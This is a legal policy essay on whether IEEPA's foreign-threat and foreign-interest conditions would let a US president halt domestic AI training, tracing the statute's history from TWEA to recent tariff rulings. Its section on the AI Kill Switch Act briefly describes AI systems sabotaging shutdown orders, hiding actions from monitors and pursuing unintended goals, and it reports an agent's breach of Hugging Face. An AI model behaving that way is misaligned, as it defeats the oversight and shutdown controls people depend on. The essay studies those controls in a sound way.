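# IEEPA's foreign-threat and foreign-interest requirements as limits on halting AI training in the United States

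## What IEEPA allows and why it is considered for stopping AI training

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 federal statute that lets the president control or forbid economic transactions during a declared national emergency. It is the main legal basis for US economic sanctions. When the government freezes the American bank accounts of a hostile state or a terrorist group, the order usually rests on IEEPA. Congress based the statute on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA) but made it narrower. Presidents have still used it heavily. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service reference work, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) counted 69 emergencies invoking it by January 2024. Casey and colleagues' September 2025 update counted 77, of which 46 were still in effect.

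Researchers in AI policy have looked at whether a president could use IEEPA against an American company training an AI model in an American data centre. A training run is the computation that produces a model, often using many thousands of chips for weeks or months. People who fear what a very capable model might do, or what others might do with it, have reason to want a way to halt the run before the model exists. IEEPA gives the president sweeping powers, but Congress attached two conditions to them, both concerning foreign countries.

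### Sections 1701 and 1702

Under the foreign-threat requirement in section 1701, the emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. Under the foreign-interest requirement in section 1702(a)(1)(B), the president may act only on property in which a foreign country, or a national of one, has any interest.

Section 1701 also requires that the threat be to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, and that the president first declare an emergency about that specific threat. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president may not use the powers "for any other purpose", and a new threat requires a new declaration.

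Section 1702 then lists the president's powers. Paragraph (A) covers foreign exchange, the import and export of currency and securities, and bank transfers to the extent that they involve a foreign interest. Paragraph (B), the one relevant to AI, is very broad. Its powers include investigating, regulating, compelling, nullifying and prohibiting actions involving property, such as holding, using, transferring, exporting or dealing in it. Most sanctions block property, which means that nobody may use or transfer it without permission, although the owner keeps title. Paragraph (C) allows the president to take title, but only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it.

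Under paragraph (B), the property must be subject to a foreign interest, but the person who receives the order need not be foreign. The president may direct "any person" subject to US jurisdiction, which plainly includes a US company with American managers. Whether the power reaches an AI developer therefore depends on whether anyone foreign has an interest in the property it uses, not on the developer's nationality. Section 1702(b) excludes a few subjects from the power, including personal communications, most humanitarian donations, travel, and the import or export of information and informational materials.

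### From declaration to termination

Before using IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the statute that confers any emergency power before using it. Neither act defines "national emergency" or imposes a waiting period.

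The president normally invokes IEEPA through an executive order, which can both declare the emergency and impose the prohibitions. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and immediately report to it what the threat is, why its source lies substantially abroad, which powers the order uses and why they are necessary. Further reports are due at least every six months. Congress does not have to approve the order.

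Agencies then write the detailed rules. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does this for most sanctions, though presidents have also given IEEPA tasks to the Commerce Department. The rules define the order's terms and set up licences, which permit something the order otherwise forbids. A licence may cover one transaction or a whole class of them, and it may carry conditions. Licensing makes the power more flexible than a plain ban because an agency could, in principle, prohibit a category of activity and then allow it for those who meet its conditions.

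Violating an IEEPA order, rule or licence can bring civil and criminal penalties. The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments raised the fixed amount to $377,700 from 15 January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that the amount stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data used for the yearly adjustment. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

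A $377,700 penalty is trivial for a large AI developer, so the alternative maximum, twice the value of the transaction, matters more. A forbidden purchase of $100 million worth of computing would expose the buyer to a civil penalty of up to $200 million. If a company kept running chips it already owned, it is less clear what "the transaction" would be, and the prospect of prison for its executives is probably the stronger deterrent.

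An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it within the preceding ninety days. In practice, presidents publish it. The first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared on 14 November 1979 over the hostages in Iran, is still in force. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records a continuation notice of 5 November 2025. Casey and colleagues note that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade. A president who halted AI training, intending the halt to last a few months, would therefore face no outside deadline for lifting the order.

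Congress can end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president, by concurrent resolution. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that legislative vetoes of this kind are unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress substituted the joint resolution.

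The House voted 219 to 211 on 11 February 2026 to terminate the emergency behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. Overriding a veto would have taken 287 of those 430 votes. Such resolutions get fast-track treatment, with deadlines for committees and immunity from the Senate filibuster, but House leaders had kept this one off the floor for months by adopting a special rule. The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs nine days after the vote by ruling that IEEPA does not authorise them. Courts are a more realistic check on an IEEPA order than Congress is, and a company challenging an order in court would raise the two foreign requirements among its first arguments.

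### A training run in legal terms

US law does not treat a training run as a single legal object, so an order to stop one would have to target at least one of the legally recognised things that make it up.

The chips are goods. The developer may own them, lease them or, very often, rent their use from a cloud company, which gives it a service contract but no property in the hardware. The data centre is land and a building, with a landlord or an owner and usually a lender with a security claim on it. Electricity is supplied under a contract, and the researchers and engineers work under employment contracts. Training data and software come with copyrights and licences, some belonging to the developer and some to others.

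The training run also produces the model's weights, the numbers that together with its architecture make up the working model. Developers save copies at intervals, so partly trained versions exist long before the run ends. Developers usually guard the weights file as a trade secret. The legal status of weights is less settled than that of a chip or a building, partly because it is unclear how far the law treats them as speech.

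Section 1702 does not mention training, manufacture, or research. Its closest terms are "use" and "dealing in", which always apply to property. An IEEPA order against a training run would therefore prohibit using certain chips, performing certain contracts, or handling certain weights. A foreigner may have an interest in some of these but not others, even within the same company and the same run.

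Two hypothetical companies illustrate the differences. Both are incorporated in the United States and plan identical large training runs on US soil.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Foreign funds hold 15% of the shares | US owners only |
| Chips and data centre | Half of its chips are in a US data centre that a foreign lender financed | Owns all its chips; no foreign lender |
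| Customers | 30% of revenue comes from abroad | US customers only |

If the model is hazardous, it is equally hazardous whether A or B trains it, so a president who wanted to stop the run at A would have just as much reason to stop it at B. A differs from B only in its foreign shareholders, lender and customers, and the power in section 1702(a)(1)(B) depends on links of that kind.

### Why the statute comes up at all

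IEEPA is attractive because it is fast. A president can declare an emergency and issue a binding order on the same day without a new law, and criminal penalties for violations already exist. Few federal powers over private business work this way, and none of them was written to address AI.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published in July 2024 by Bullock (2024) and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, is the most thorough survey of the alternatives. It ranks, by likely usefulness, existing powers that might help the government track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry toward national defence, ranks first, and export controls rank second. Emergency powers rank third of eleven, and the abstract lists IEEPA among the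 "particularly promising" authorities.

That endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because the paper deliberately included powers that would face serious legal challenge and did not estimate how any of them would fare in court. Its examples of what IEEPA might do were also modest. A foreign company might have to meet safety conditions before selling access to a model in the United States, or a US developer might have to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Both are controls on cross-border trade, and neither would stop a company from training a model in its own country.

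The Institute for Law & AI survey's short answer to whether existing law could support full oversight of frontier AI is "no". The survey takes the view that a comprehensive licensing programme for a transformative technology is for Congress to create. But halting one training run in an emergency is a much smaller undertaking than licensing an industry, and a statute might conceivably support an emergency halt even if it cannot support licensing.

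Lawfare, a publication on national security law, listed IEEPA among the statutes that might let the president require vetting of AI models, but wrote that it "can be dismissed fairly easily". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law could constrain dangerous AI research, begins its discussion of administrative law with the principle that authority must come from Congress. War on the Rocks reported that when the government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it cited export-control law rather than IEEPA.

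### The AI Kill Switch Act

If existing powers are poorly suited to halting AI training, Congress could create a new one. The closest proposal to an express shutdown power under discussion in late 2026 is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cited that breach and complained that the Commerce Department had had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's systems.

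The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to do any of those things after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended behaviour. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

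The bill's shutdown power does not depend on a foreign threat or a foreign interest, so it would apply equally to Companies A and B. For domestic shutdowns, this is the bill's main advantage over IEEPA.

As introduced, the bill mostly would not reach training. It covers a system only if its development took more than $100 million worth of computing, the company already offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in training has no customers or revenue, so it would not qualify. A developer with a successful product on the market would come under the bill for that product but could go on training its successor. The power also applies only after an incident has happened, and incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast (2026), in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic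 Leadership*, pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill therefore probably would not have covered that breach, even though the breach prompted it.

The bill's language leaves some room to cover training. The Secretary would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and the list of measures an order "may include" is not exhaustive. An order to stop running a deployed model could also interrupt its further training, because much of modern training consists of having a model produce answers and scoring them. But the bill's sponsors describe it as being about deployed models, and a company facing such an order would argue in court that using it to stop training stretches the bill.

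A rival bill from the same day, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training of a frontier model as well as its deployment and internal use. The bill has become part of a dispute over how far federal rules should displace state AI laws, and Lieu opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling.

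Neither bill is law. At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, where it had been since July. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, shows twelve cosponsors by 19 October and no recorded votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

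## How Congress removed domestic transactions from the emergency power in 1977

TWEA, the 1917 statute on which Congress based IEEPA, once allowed a president to give American businesses orders about transactions that involved nobody abroad. Franklin Roosevelt did so in 1933 and again in 1941. In 1977 Congress withdrew that power for peacetime emergencies, largely through IEEPA's foreign-threat and foreign-interest requirements. If a president ordered an American company to stop training a model, the company's lawyers would point out that the order was much like Roosevelt's.

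### From a wartime law to a peacetime one

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Most of the act dealt with enemies, but section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange, exports of gold and silver, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and any foreign country. In a brief for the Supreme Court's tariff case, the Professors of U.S. Foreign Relations Law (2025) stress that this power covered dealings with everyone abroad, whether enemy or not. The president could use it only in wartime, and section 5(b) exempted credits "relating solely to transactions to be executed wholly within the United States".

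Both limits disappeared in March 1933. Two days after taking office, during a banking panic, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for four days, citing section 5(b) as his authority. The country was at peace, and most of the suspended transactions were domestic. Herbert Hoover had considered the same step in the last days of his presidency. Casey and colleagues report that his attorney general saw only a "shoe string" of legal support and advised against acting without a promise that Congress would ratify the order.

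Congress ratified Roosevelt's order on 9 March. The House had no copies of the Emergency Banking Relief Act, so the Speaker read a draft aloud, and members passed it after 38 minutes of debate. The Act allowed the president to use section 5(b) in "any other period of national emergency" that he declared, and it deleted the exemption for domestic transactions. According to *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), the House Committee on International Relations' report accompanying the IEEPA bill, members knew that this grant was unusual but thought the crisis justified powers that presidents should not normally have in peacetime.

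Roosevelt used the new power within a month. Executive Order 6102 of 5 April 1933 required people to hand over their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to the Federal Reserve system by 1 May, apart from small exempt amounts. It applied even to gold held inside the United States by Americans who had never dealt with a foreigner. Restrictions on holding gold lasted for decades. Eisenhower adjusted them in 1960 and Kennedy in 1962, both under the emergency that Roosevelt had declared in 1933.

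The consumer credit order of 1941 is the closest precedent for an order against a domestic industry. Military spending was pushing up prices, and Roosevelt wanted to restrain buying on credit. Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act covered payments and transfers of credit involving a "banking institution", and it let the president define its terms. In Executive Order 8843 of 9 August 1941, Roosevelt treated shops that sold durable goods on credit as banking institutions. The Federal Reserve Board could then set the credit terms that a store selling refrigerators by instalments offered its customers. The House Committee on International Relations later thought the order appeared to exceed section 5(b), but Congress had ratified it in December 1941 in the First War Powers Act.

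Two later uses of the power also bound American companies, but both concerned money or goods crossing the border. On 1 January 1968, Lyndon Johnson limited how much US companies could invest abroad, to protect the dollar after Britain devalued the pound. His Executive Order 11387 relied on the emergency that Harry Truman had declared over Korea in 1950. The controls lasted until 1974.

On 15 August 1971, Richard Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a 10% surcharge on dutiable imports. His proclamation did not mention the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), which government lawyers invoked only after an importer, Yoshida International, sued. Casey and colleagues think the drafters wanted to avoid the embarrassment of using a statute with that name against allies, but worded the proclamation to keep the option open. The Professors of U.S. Foreign Relations Law give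 more weight to the fact that Nixon cited only trade legislation. An appeals court accepted the TWEA argument in 1975. That ruling became important in the litigation over President Trump's tariffs, but it has little bearing on a business whose activity never leaves the country.

### What Congress found in the 1970s

After Vietnam and Watergate, Congress began to examine the emergency powers it had given the president. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), co-chaired by Frank Church and Charles Mathias, did the early work. Casey and colleagues recount that the committee found the country had technically been in a state of emergency since 9 March 1933. Four declared emergencies were still in force, and at least 470 statutes gave the president significant emergency powers with no time limit. Mathias observed that most Americans had lived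 their whole lives under emergency government.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 dealt with emergencies in general but left section 5(b) for separate study, because the embargoes on Cuba, North Korea and other countries depended on it. The House Committee on International Relations took on that study, and its June 1977 report, House Report 95-459, called section 5(b) "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" over the domestic and international economy.

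The committee objected that emergencies never ended and that presidents used them for unrelated purposes. The emergency of 1950 had begun with the Korean War, but by 1968 the president was using it to limit American investment in Europe. The committee also objected to the statute's breadth. Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor at New York University, testified that the statute contained no criteria at all, and that the president's power over property and transactions was virtually unlimited so long as there was some foreign connection. The power was even broader than he described, since the bank holiday and the credit controls had needed no foreign connection.

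Senate Report 95-466 of October 1977 also objected to using old emergencies for new purposes. According to Casey and colleagues, it cited Johnson's investment controls and Gerald Ford's use of Nixon's 1971 emergency to continue export controls when the export statute lapsed in 1976.

### What the 1977 Act changed

President Carter signed *Public Law 95-223* (U.S. Congress, 1977) on 28 December 1977. Title I removed the words Congress had added to TWEA in 1933 to allow its use in peacetime emergencies, so section 5(b) again applied only in wartime. Existing embargoes could continue if the president renewed them each year. Title II was IEEPA, which the House Committee on International Relations intended as a more restricted set of powers for emergencies short of war.

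In its section-by-section analysis, the committee listed four powers that a president would keep in a declared war but would not have under IEEPA:

- taking title to foreign property, which lawyers call vesting;
- regulating purely domestic transactions;
- regulating gold or bullion;
- seizing records.

A footnote cites "hoarding of gold by U.S. citizens" and "the extension of consumer credit by U.S. businesses" as purely domestic transactions that presidents had regulated under section 5(b). Roosevelt issued the gold order in 1933 and the credit order in 1941. Elsewhere the committee wrote that the bill left out authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances". The phrase about transactions corresponds to the foreign-interest requirement, and the one about circumstances to the foreign-threat requirement.

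Congress removed the emergency power over domestic transactions by wording particular grants of power in IEEPA differently from those in the earlier statute. IEEPA has no clause that forbids regulating domestic transactions.

| Subject | TWEA section 5(b) before the reform | IEEPA as enacted in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and credit through banks | Any payment or transfer | Only to the extent that a foreign country or national has an interest |
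| Gold and silver | Import, export, hoarding, melting and earmarking | No mention |
| Currency and securities | Import, export and hoarding | Import and export only |
| Other dealings in property | Only if a foreign country or national has any interest | The same words |
| Title to foreign property | President could take it | No such power |
| Records | President could demand or seize them | President can demand them |

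The power in the row on banks mattered most. Almost every business pays its suppliers and staff through a bank, so a president who can forbid any bank payment can stop almost any business. Under the old section 5(b), a president could at least have argued for the power to halt a wholly American company like Company B by forbidding banks to process its payments for chips, electricity and wages. IEEPA rules that out unless someone foreign has an interest in the payments.

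The row on other dealings in property matters just as much for AI, because it did not change. The power over the use of property, the most natural basis for an order about chips or model weights, already required a foreign interest under TWEA, so it would not have covered Company B's chips in 1976 either. Congress took away the power over banks and gold, which had allowed Roosevelt to do something similar to shutting down American factories or laboratories. But TWEA never expressly included a general power to shut them down, so it is slightly misleading to say that Congress took one away.

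The Supreme Court described the change similarly in *Regan v. Wald* (1984), a case about travel to Cuba. It considered IEEPA's powers essentially the same as TWEA's, and noted the House committee's four omissions in a footnote. A lawyer defending a broad order would quote the Court's comparison of the two statutes, although an opponent would cite the footnote.

The House bill would have let Congress veto IEEPA regulations. The House Committee on International Relations cited Roosevelt's treatment of shops as banks as an example of why Congress needed this power. The Act as passed contains no such veto, and *INS v. Chadha* would have invalidated one anyway. The Act lets the president issue "regulations prescribing definitions", so a president could try the 1941 method again and define a foreign "interest" loosely enough to cover Company B. The company's practical remedy would be to persuade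 a court that the definition went beyond the statute.

### Whether an order to stop training would revive the 1941 power

There is a straightforward argument that the 1977 change rules out an order halting AI training inside the United States. In 1941 the president ordered American businesses to restrict instalment credit, a lawful domestic activity, because he thought it was doing economic harm. A congressional committee later described that order as the regulation of a purely domestic transaction, and Congress wrote IEEPA without the power to issue it. An order telling an American developer to stop running its own chips in Texas would have the same form. An AI model may be far more dangerous than instalment credit was in 1941, but neither the committee nor the Act made an exception for serious domestic dangers.

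This argument seems right for Company B, which has no foreign owners, lenders or customers. A president would need to find some other foreign interest in its property, or define "foreign interest" broadly enough to create one.

This argument is weaker for Company A, because the committee wrote "purely domestic" and a transaction involving a foreign interest may not be purely domestic. Section 1702 supports this reading, since it applies to American companies as well as foreign ones and makes no exception for property on US soil, such as a data centre in Texas.

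The government concluded early on that IEEPA could reach conduct inside the United States if it involved property in which a foreign country had an interest. In November 1979, during the hostage crisis, President Carter froze Iranian government assets, and banks in New York had to stop paying out Iran's deposits. The following June, the attorney general asked whether Carter could also stop Americans from suing Iran in American courts. The plaintiffs, the courts and much of the money were in the United States. *Presidential Power to Regulate Domestic Litigation Involving Iranian Assets* (1980), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that he could if the claim concerned property in which Iran had an interest. IEEPA covers "exercising any right, power, or privilege" with respect to such property, and the office regarded a lawsuit as an exercise of a right.

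The Justice Department reasoned that Congress knew how inventively presidents had used TWEA and had still copied its property paragraph into IEEPA unchanged. It also saw no reason to read an emergency power over foreign affairs more narrowly than its words and the Constitution allowed. But it wrote that IEEPA "does not confer plenary power upon the President to regulate all things foreign", and that the president had no power under it without property in which there was a foreign interest. It doubted that IEEPA covered a simple injury claim against Iran that involved no Iranian property.

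A year later, in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court set a narrower limit. It held that IEEPA allowed the president to cancel the court orders by which American creditors had attached Iranian assets, but not to suspend the creditors' underlying claims, because a claim against Iran was not in itself a dealing in Iranian property. The Court upheld the suspension on other grounds. The president could therefore use IEEPA against Americans acting at home, but only to the extent that foreign property was involved. This would give a president some help in stopping Company A but none in stopping Company B.

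Presidents have since used IEEPA against American companies many times. In January 1986, President Reagan ordered an end to most business with Libya. Licences let American oil companies keep operating there only until the end of June. In March 1995, Conoco gave up a contract of about $1 billion to develop Iranian oil fields after President Clinton barred Americans from such deals. In August 2023, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. His order resembled Johnson's in 1968, except that he declared a new emergency for it, as the 1977 Act requires.

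The House Committee on International Relations wrote that if the export-control statute lapsed, a president could declare an emergency and use IEEPA to keep the controls in force. Presidents did this several times, most notably from 2001 to 2018. Where American manufacturers needed a licence to ship a machine abroad during those seventeen years, the requirement rested on an IEEPA order.

These examples show that IEEPA can be used against Americans as well as foreigners. They are less useful as precedents for halting a training run, because in each case the foreign element was part of the activity that the president wanted to stop. The oil companies were working in Libya, Conoco was contracting with Iran, and the investors and exporters were sending money or goods out of the country. A foreign fund's 15% stake in Company A is much less connected to the training in the data centre.

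### The 2019 dispute over leaving China

On 23 August 2019, during a round of tariff increases between the United States and China, President Trump wrote on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered to immediately start looking for an alternative to China", including by making their products at home. That night he cited IEEPA and added "Case closed!" He issued no executive order. Two days later, at a summit in France, he said he had the right to declare an emergency but had no plan to do so.

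The statute probably allowed much of what he wanted. An American company that manufactures in China has Chinese landlords, suppliers and banks, so a foreign interest would be easy to find in most of its dealings there. After declaring an emergency, a president could have banned new investment in China or payments to Chinese suppliers, much as Reagan had done with Libya. The economic damage would have been far greater than with Libya, and companies would have disputed whether a trading relationship that earlier presidents had encouraged was an "unusual and extraordinary" threat.

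The order to bring production home is much harder to defend. IEEPA lets a president "direct and compel" only actions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Building a factory in Ohio on American land with American money involves no such property. A president could have made doing business in China unattractive or illegal and left the companies to decide where to go next.

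An order to halt training would be on the weaker side of that line, because it also concerns what an American company does with its own facilities at home. The 1977 committee did not say how to treat a case like Company A's, where the work is domestic but some of the funding is foreign. The committee wrote that IEEPA should be "clearly limited to the regulation of international economic transactions", and also that the Act left out "purely domestic" ones. Running chips in Texas for a company with some foreign shareholders does not clearly fit either description. A judge who gave weight to the committee's purpose might see the foreign interest as a pretext for regulating domestic activity, while one who kept to the text would ask only whether the interest exists.

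## The requirement of a threat from abroad

The foreign-threat requirement in section 1701 concerns where a danger comes from, so the nationality of a company's owners and customers does not affect whether it is met. If a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal an AI model, the threat is foreign whether the model belongs to Company A or Company B. If the danger is that the model will escape its developer's control, A's foreign shareholders do not make that danger foreign.

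### The conditions in section 1701

In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), a case about President Trump's tariffs, the U.S. Court of International Trade divided section 1701 into four conditions. The threat must have a foreign source, it must be unusual and extraordinary, the president must have declared an emergency about it, and the president's use of IEEPA must "deal with" it.

IEEPA does not define "unusual and extraordinary". The businesses and states that challenged the tariffs argued that the trade deficit was too old and familiar to qualify. Four dissenting judges in the Federal Circuit's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) rejected that argument. They pointed to the president's findings that the annual goods deficit had grown by over 40% in five years and that a surplus in farm trade had become a projected deficit of $49 billion. They added that nobody had denied that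 trade conditions can worsen gradually and then suddenly reach a crisis, as a failing company's finances do. A president would have less trouble showing that a threat from advanced AI is unusual and extraordinary, because the technology's most worrying abilities are recent.

The word "substantial" in IEEPA's condition about the threat's source matters for AI. IEEPA gives no figure, and in ordinary legal usage a substantial part is a considerable one, which may be less than half. A threat can therefore have important American causes and still qualify. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) paraphrased the condition as a threat originating "primarily" abroad, which sounds stricter, but the decision did not depend on "primarily".

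The other is "source", which concerns where a threat begins, regardless of whether the harm falls on Americans at home or on foreigners. In 2024 Congress used fuller wording for a narrower power. Under the U.S. Code's *Confronting asymmetric and malicious cyber activities*, the president may sanction foreigners for serious cyber activities "originating from, or directed by persons located" wholly or substantially outside the country. Those words plainly cover a hacker in Minsk who attacks through a rented server in Virginia. Section 1701 does not mention where a threat is directed from, but it would be odd to say that such an attack had its source in Virginia.

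The list of protected interests excludes very little. Section 1701 of the U.S. Code requires a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and any AI accident or attack large enough to justify halting a training run would endanger national security or the economy.

The last condition rules out what Lyndon Johnson did when he used the Korean War emergency to restrict investment abroad. A president today could not declare an emergency about foreign hackers and use it to halt AI training for an unrelated reason, such as AI's effect on jobs.

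### How presidents have used the requirement

The earliest IEEPA emergencies concerned hostile governments such as Iran's. Casey and colleagues describe how presidents later declared emergencies over terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. Most of the emergencies below had both American and foreign causes.

| Emergency | Threat that the president declared | American element |
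|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Executive Order 13222, 2001, and earlier orders) | Foreigners' unrestricted access to US goods and technology after the export-control statute expired | Congress had let the statute lapse |
| Cyberattacks (Executive Order 13694, 2015) | Serious attacks that people abroad carry out or direct | Attackers often use American servers |
| Technology suppliers (Executive Order 13873, 2019) | Communications technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control | American companies chose to buy it |
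| International Criminal Court (Executive Order 14203, 2025) | The court's investigations of Americans and allies | Very little |
| Trade deficits (Executive Order 14257, 2025) | Foreign trade practices and imbalances behind large, persistent deficits | American saving and borrowing also affect the deficit |

The export-control emergencies are the most useful precedents for a president concerned about AI. The goods and technology were American, and the immediate cause was that Congress had not renewed a law. Presidents still found a foreign threat, because foreigners could have obtained the technology and used it against the United States. A president could say the same about foreign access to American AI models. But the emergency orders controlled exports and did not stop American factories from making the technology.

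President Obama's cyber order uses almost the same words about origin and direction that Congress adopted in 2024. The order later became the basis for proposed rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. It originally allowed sanctions against anyone responsible for the cyberattacks it covered, including Americans, but President Trump amended it in June 2025 to limit the sanctions to foreign persons.

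The technology-supplier emergency shows that a danger inside the United States can have a foreign source. A router in an American telephone network may be a foreign threat if a supplier controlled by a hostile government built a weakness into it. According to PolicyRisk (2026), the emergency now runs until 15 May 2027. President Trump applied similar reasoning to the electricity grid on 26 August 2026. *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) describes an emergency over foreign-produced equipment, under which the energy secretary may prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose national security risks.

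The emergency over the International Criminal Court is hard to reconcile with a different requirement of section 1701, that the threat be "unusual and extraordinary." The court sits in The Hague, so its investigations are foreign, but it has existed since 2002 and cannot attack the United States. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the emergency order against two American human-rights advocates. The judge relied on their right to free speech and did not question the emergency.

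The trade emergency had the most mixed foreign and domestic causes of the five emergencies. President Trump blamed the trade policies of other countries, but the damage he described was domestic, including a "hollowing out" of American manufacturing and dependence on foreign suppliers for defence. Economists usually attribute a trade deficit partly to how much a country saves and how much its government borrows. The Federal Circuit dissenters noted that the challengers did not dispute the foreign source of the threat, so the courts never had to decide how much of a threat's source must lie abroad.

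Presidents have thus been very free in deciding that a threat is extraordinary, but somewhat more careful about its source. In each emergency in the table, the president could point to particular foreigners whose conduct or access to technology was the problem. A president declaring an emergency about an AI system that an American company built and ran in the United States would have no obvious foreigner to name.

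### Who decides whether a threat qualifies

A court is very unlikely to overturn a declaration of emergency. The National Emergencies Act gives judges no standard for deciding what counts as one. The court that upheld Nixon's import surcharge in 1975 declined to examine whether his emergency was genuine, and the Federal Circuit dissenters in 2025 thought a declaration was "likely unreviewable".

In the tariff cases, the government went further and argued that judges could not review whether the threat was unusual and extraordinary, or whether the tariffs dealt with it. It relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some matters to the elected branches, for example when the law gives judges no workable standard to apply.

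The U.S. Court of International Trade disagreed, reasoning that courts already interpret equally imprecise phrases in trade law. Antidumping duties, for instance, depend on whether imports threaten an American industry with "material injury", and judges do not automatically accept the responsible agency's answer. The court also stressed that section 1701 requires an actual unusual and extraordinary threat, and requires the president's action to deal with it. Some other statutes let a president act upon "finding" or "determining" that a fact exists, which largely leaves the president to decide whether it does.

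The government replied that the conditions would still bind the president and guide Congress in reviewing an emergency. The court answered that Congress had already set the limits in IEEPA and should not have to pass a second law, probably over a veto, to enforce them.

The Federal Circuit dissenters would have upheld all the challenged tariffs, but even they would not call section 1701 wholly unreviewable. They would defer heavily to the president's predictions and policy judgements but let a court find that an action fell outside the statute. They reasoned that the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give the president an intelligible standard when it delegates power, implies at least a presumption that courts can enforce the statute's limits. Four federal appeals courts have upheld IEEPA against nondelegation challenges in published decisions. But section 1701's limits are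 part of what makes the delegation constitutional, so the government takes a risk when it argues that no court can enforce them.

In the U.S. Supreme Court, Chief Justice Roberts treated the government's claim that courts could not review the declaration as one reason to doubt that Congress had granted so large a power. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and the Court did not decide whether the claim was correct.

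In an AI case, judges would probably accept the president's forecast of what a model could do, and intelligence reports about who was trying to steal it. They would have less reason to defer on whether a danger from an American company's own system counts as foreign. If the facts are agreed, that depends on what "source" means in IEEPA, and courts routinely interpret statutes.

### The drug-trafficking tariffs and "deal with"

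In early 2025 President Trump put a 25% tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and a 10% tariff, later 20%, on most goods from China. His orders described the threats as the failure of those governments to stop drug traffickers and other criminals. Twelve states challenged the tariffs, arguing that taxing lawful imports did not deal with these threats. They did not deny that the threats were unusual and extraordinary.

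The Court of International Trade agreed on 28 May 2025. It read "deal with" to require "a direct link between an act and the problem". A tax deals with a budget deficit by raising revenue, and a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. A duty on a lawful shipment of timber has no such link to smuggling, because it does not help catch smugglers.

The government's lawyers said the tariffs would work by pressuring the three governments to act. The court took this as a concession that the tariffs' direct effect was only to burden those countries. The president could justify nearly any use of IEEPA in the same way, and the words "deal with" would exclude nothing. The court contrasted the tariffs with two measures that other courts had upheld. Nixon's surcharge had directly affected the trade balance he was trying to correct, and limits on travel to Cuba had directly reduced the flow of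 hard currency to its government.

The government's lawyers also suggested that the tariffs would deter smugglers from hiding drugs in legitimate cargo. The court rejected this argument because the orders had not identified drugs hidden in cargo as the threat. A president who halts AI training would likewise have to justify the halt by the threat identified in the order, and government lawyers could not easily substitute a better one later.

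The court did not consider whether the tariffs were wise or likely to succeed, so even a clumsy or excessive measure could pass its test if it acted on the declared problem.

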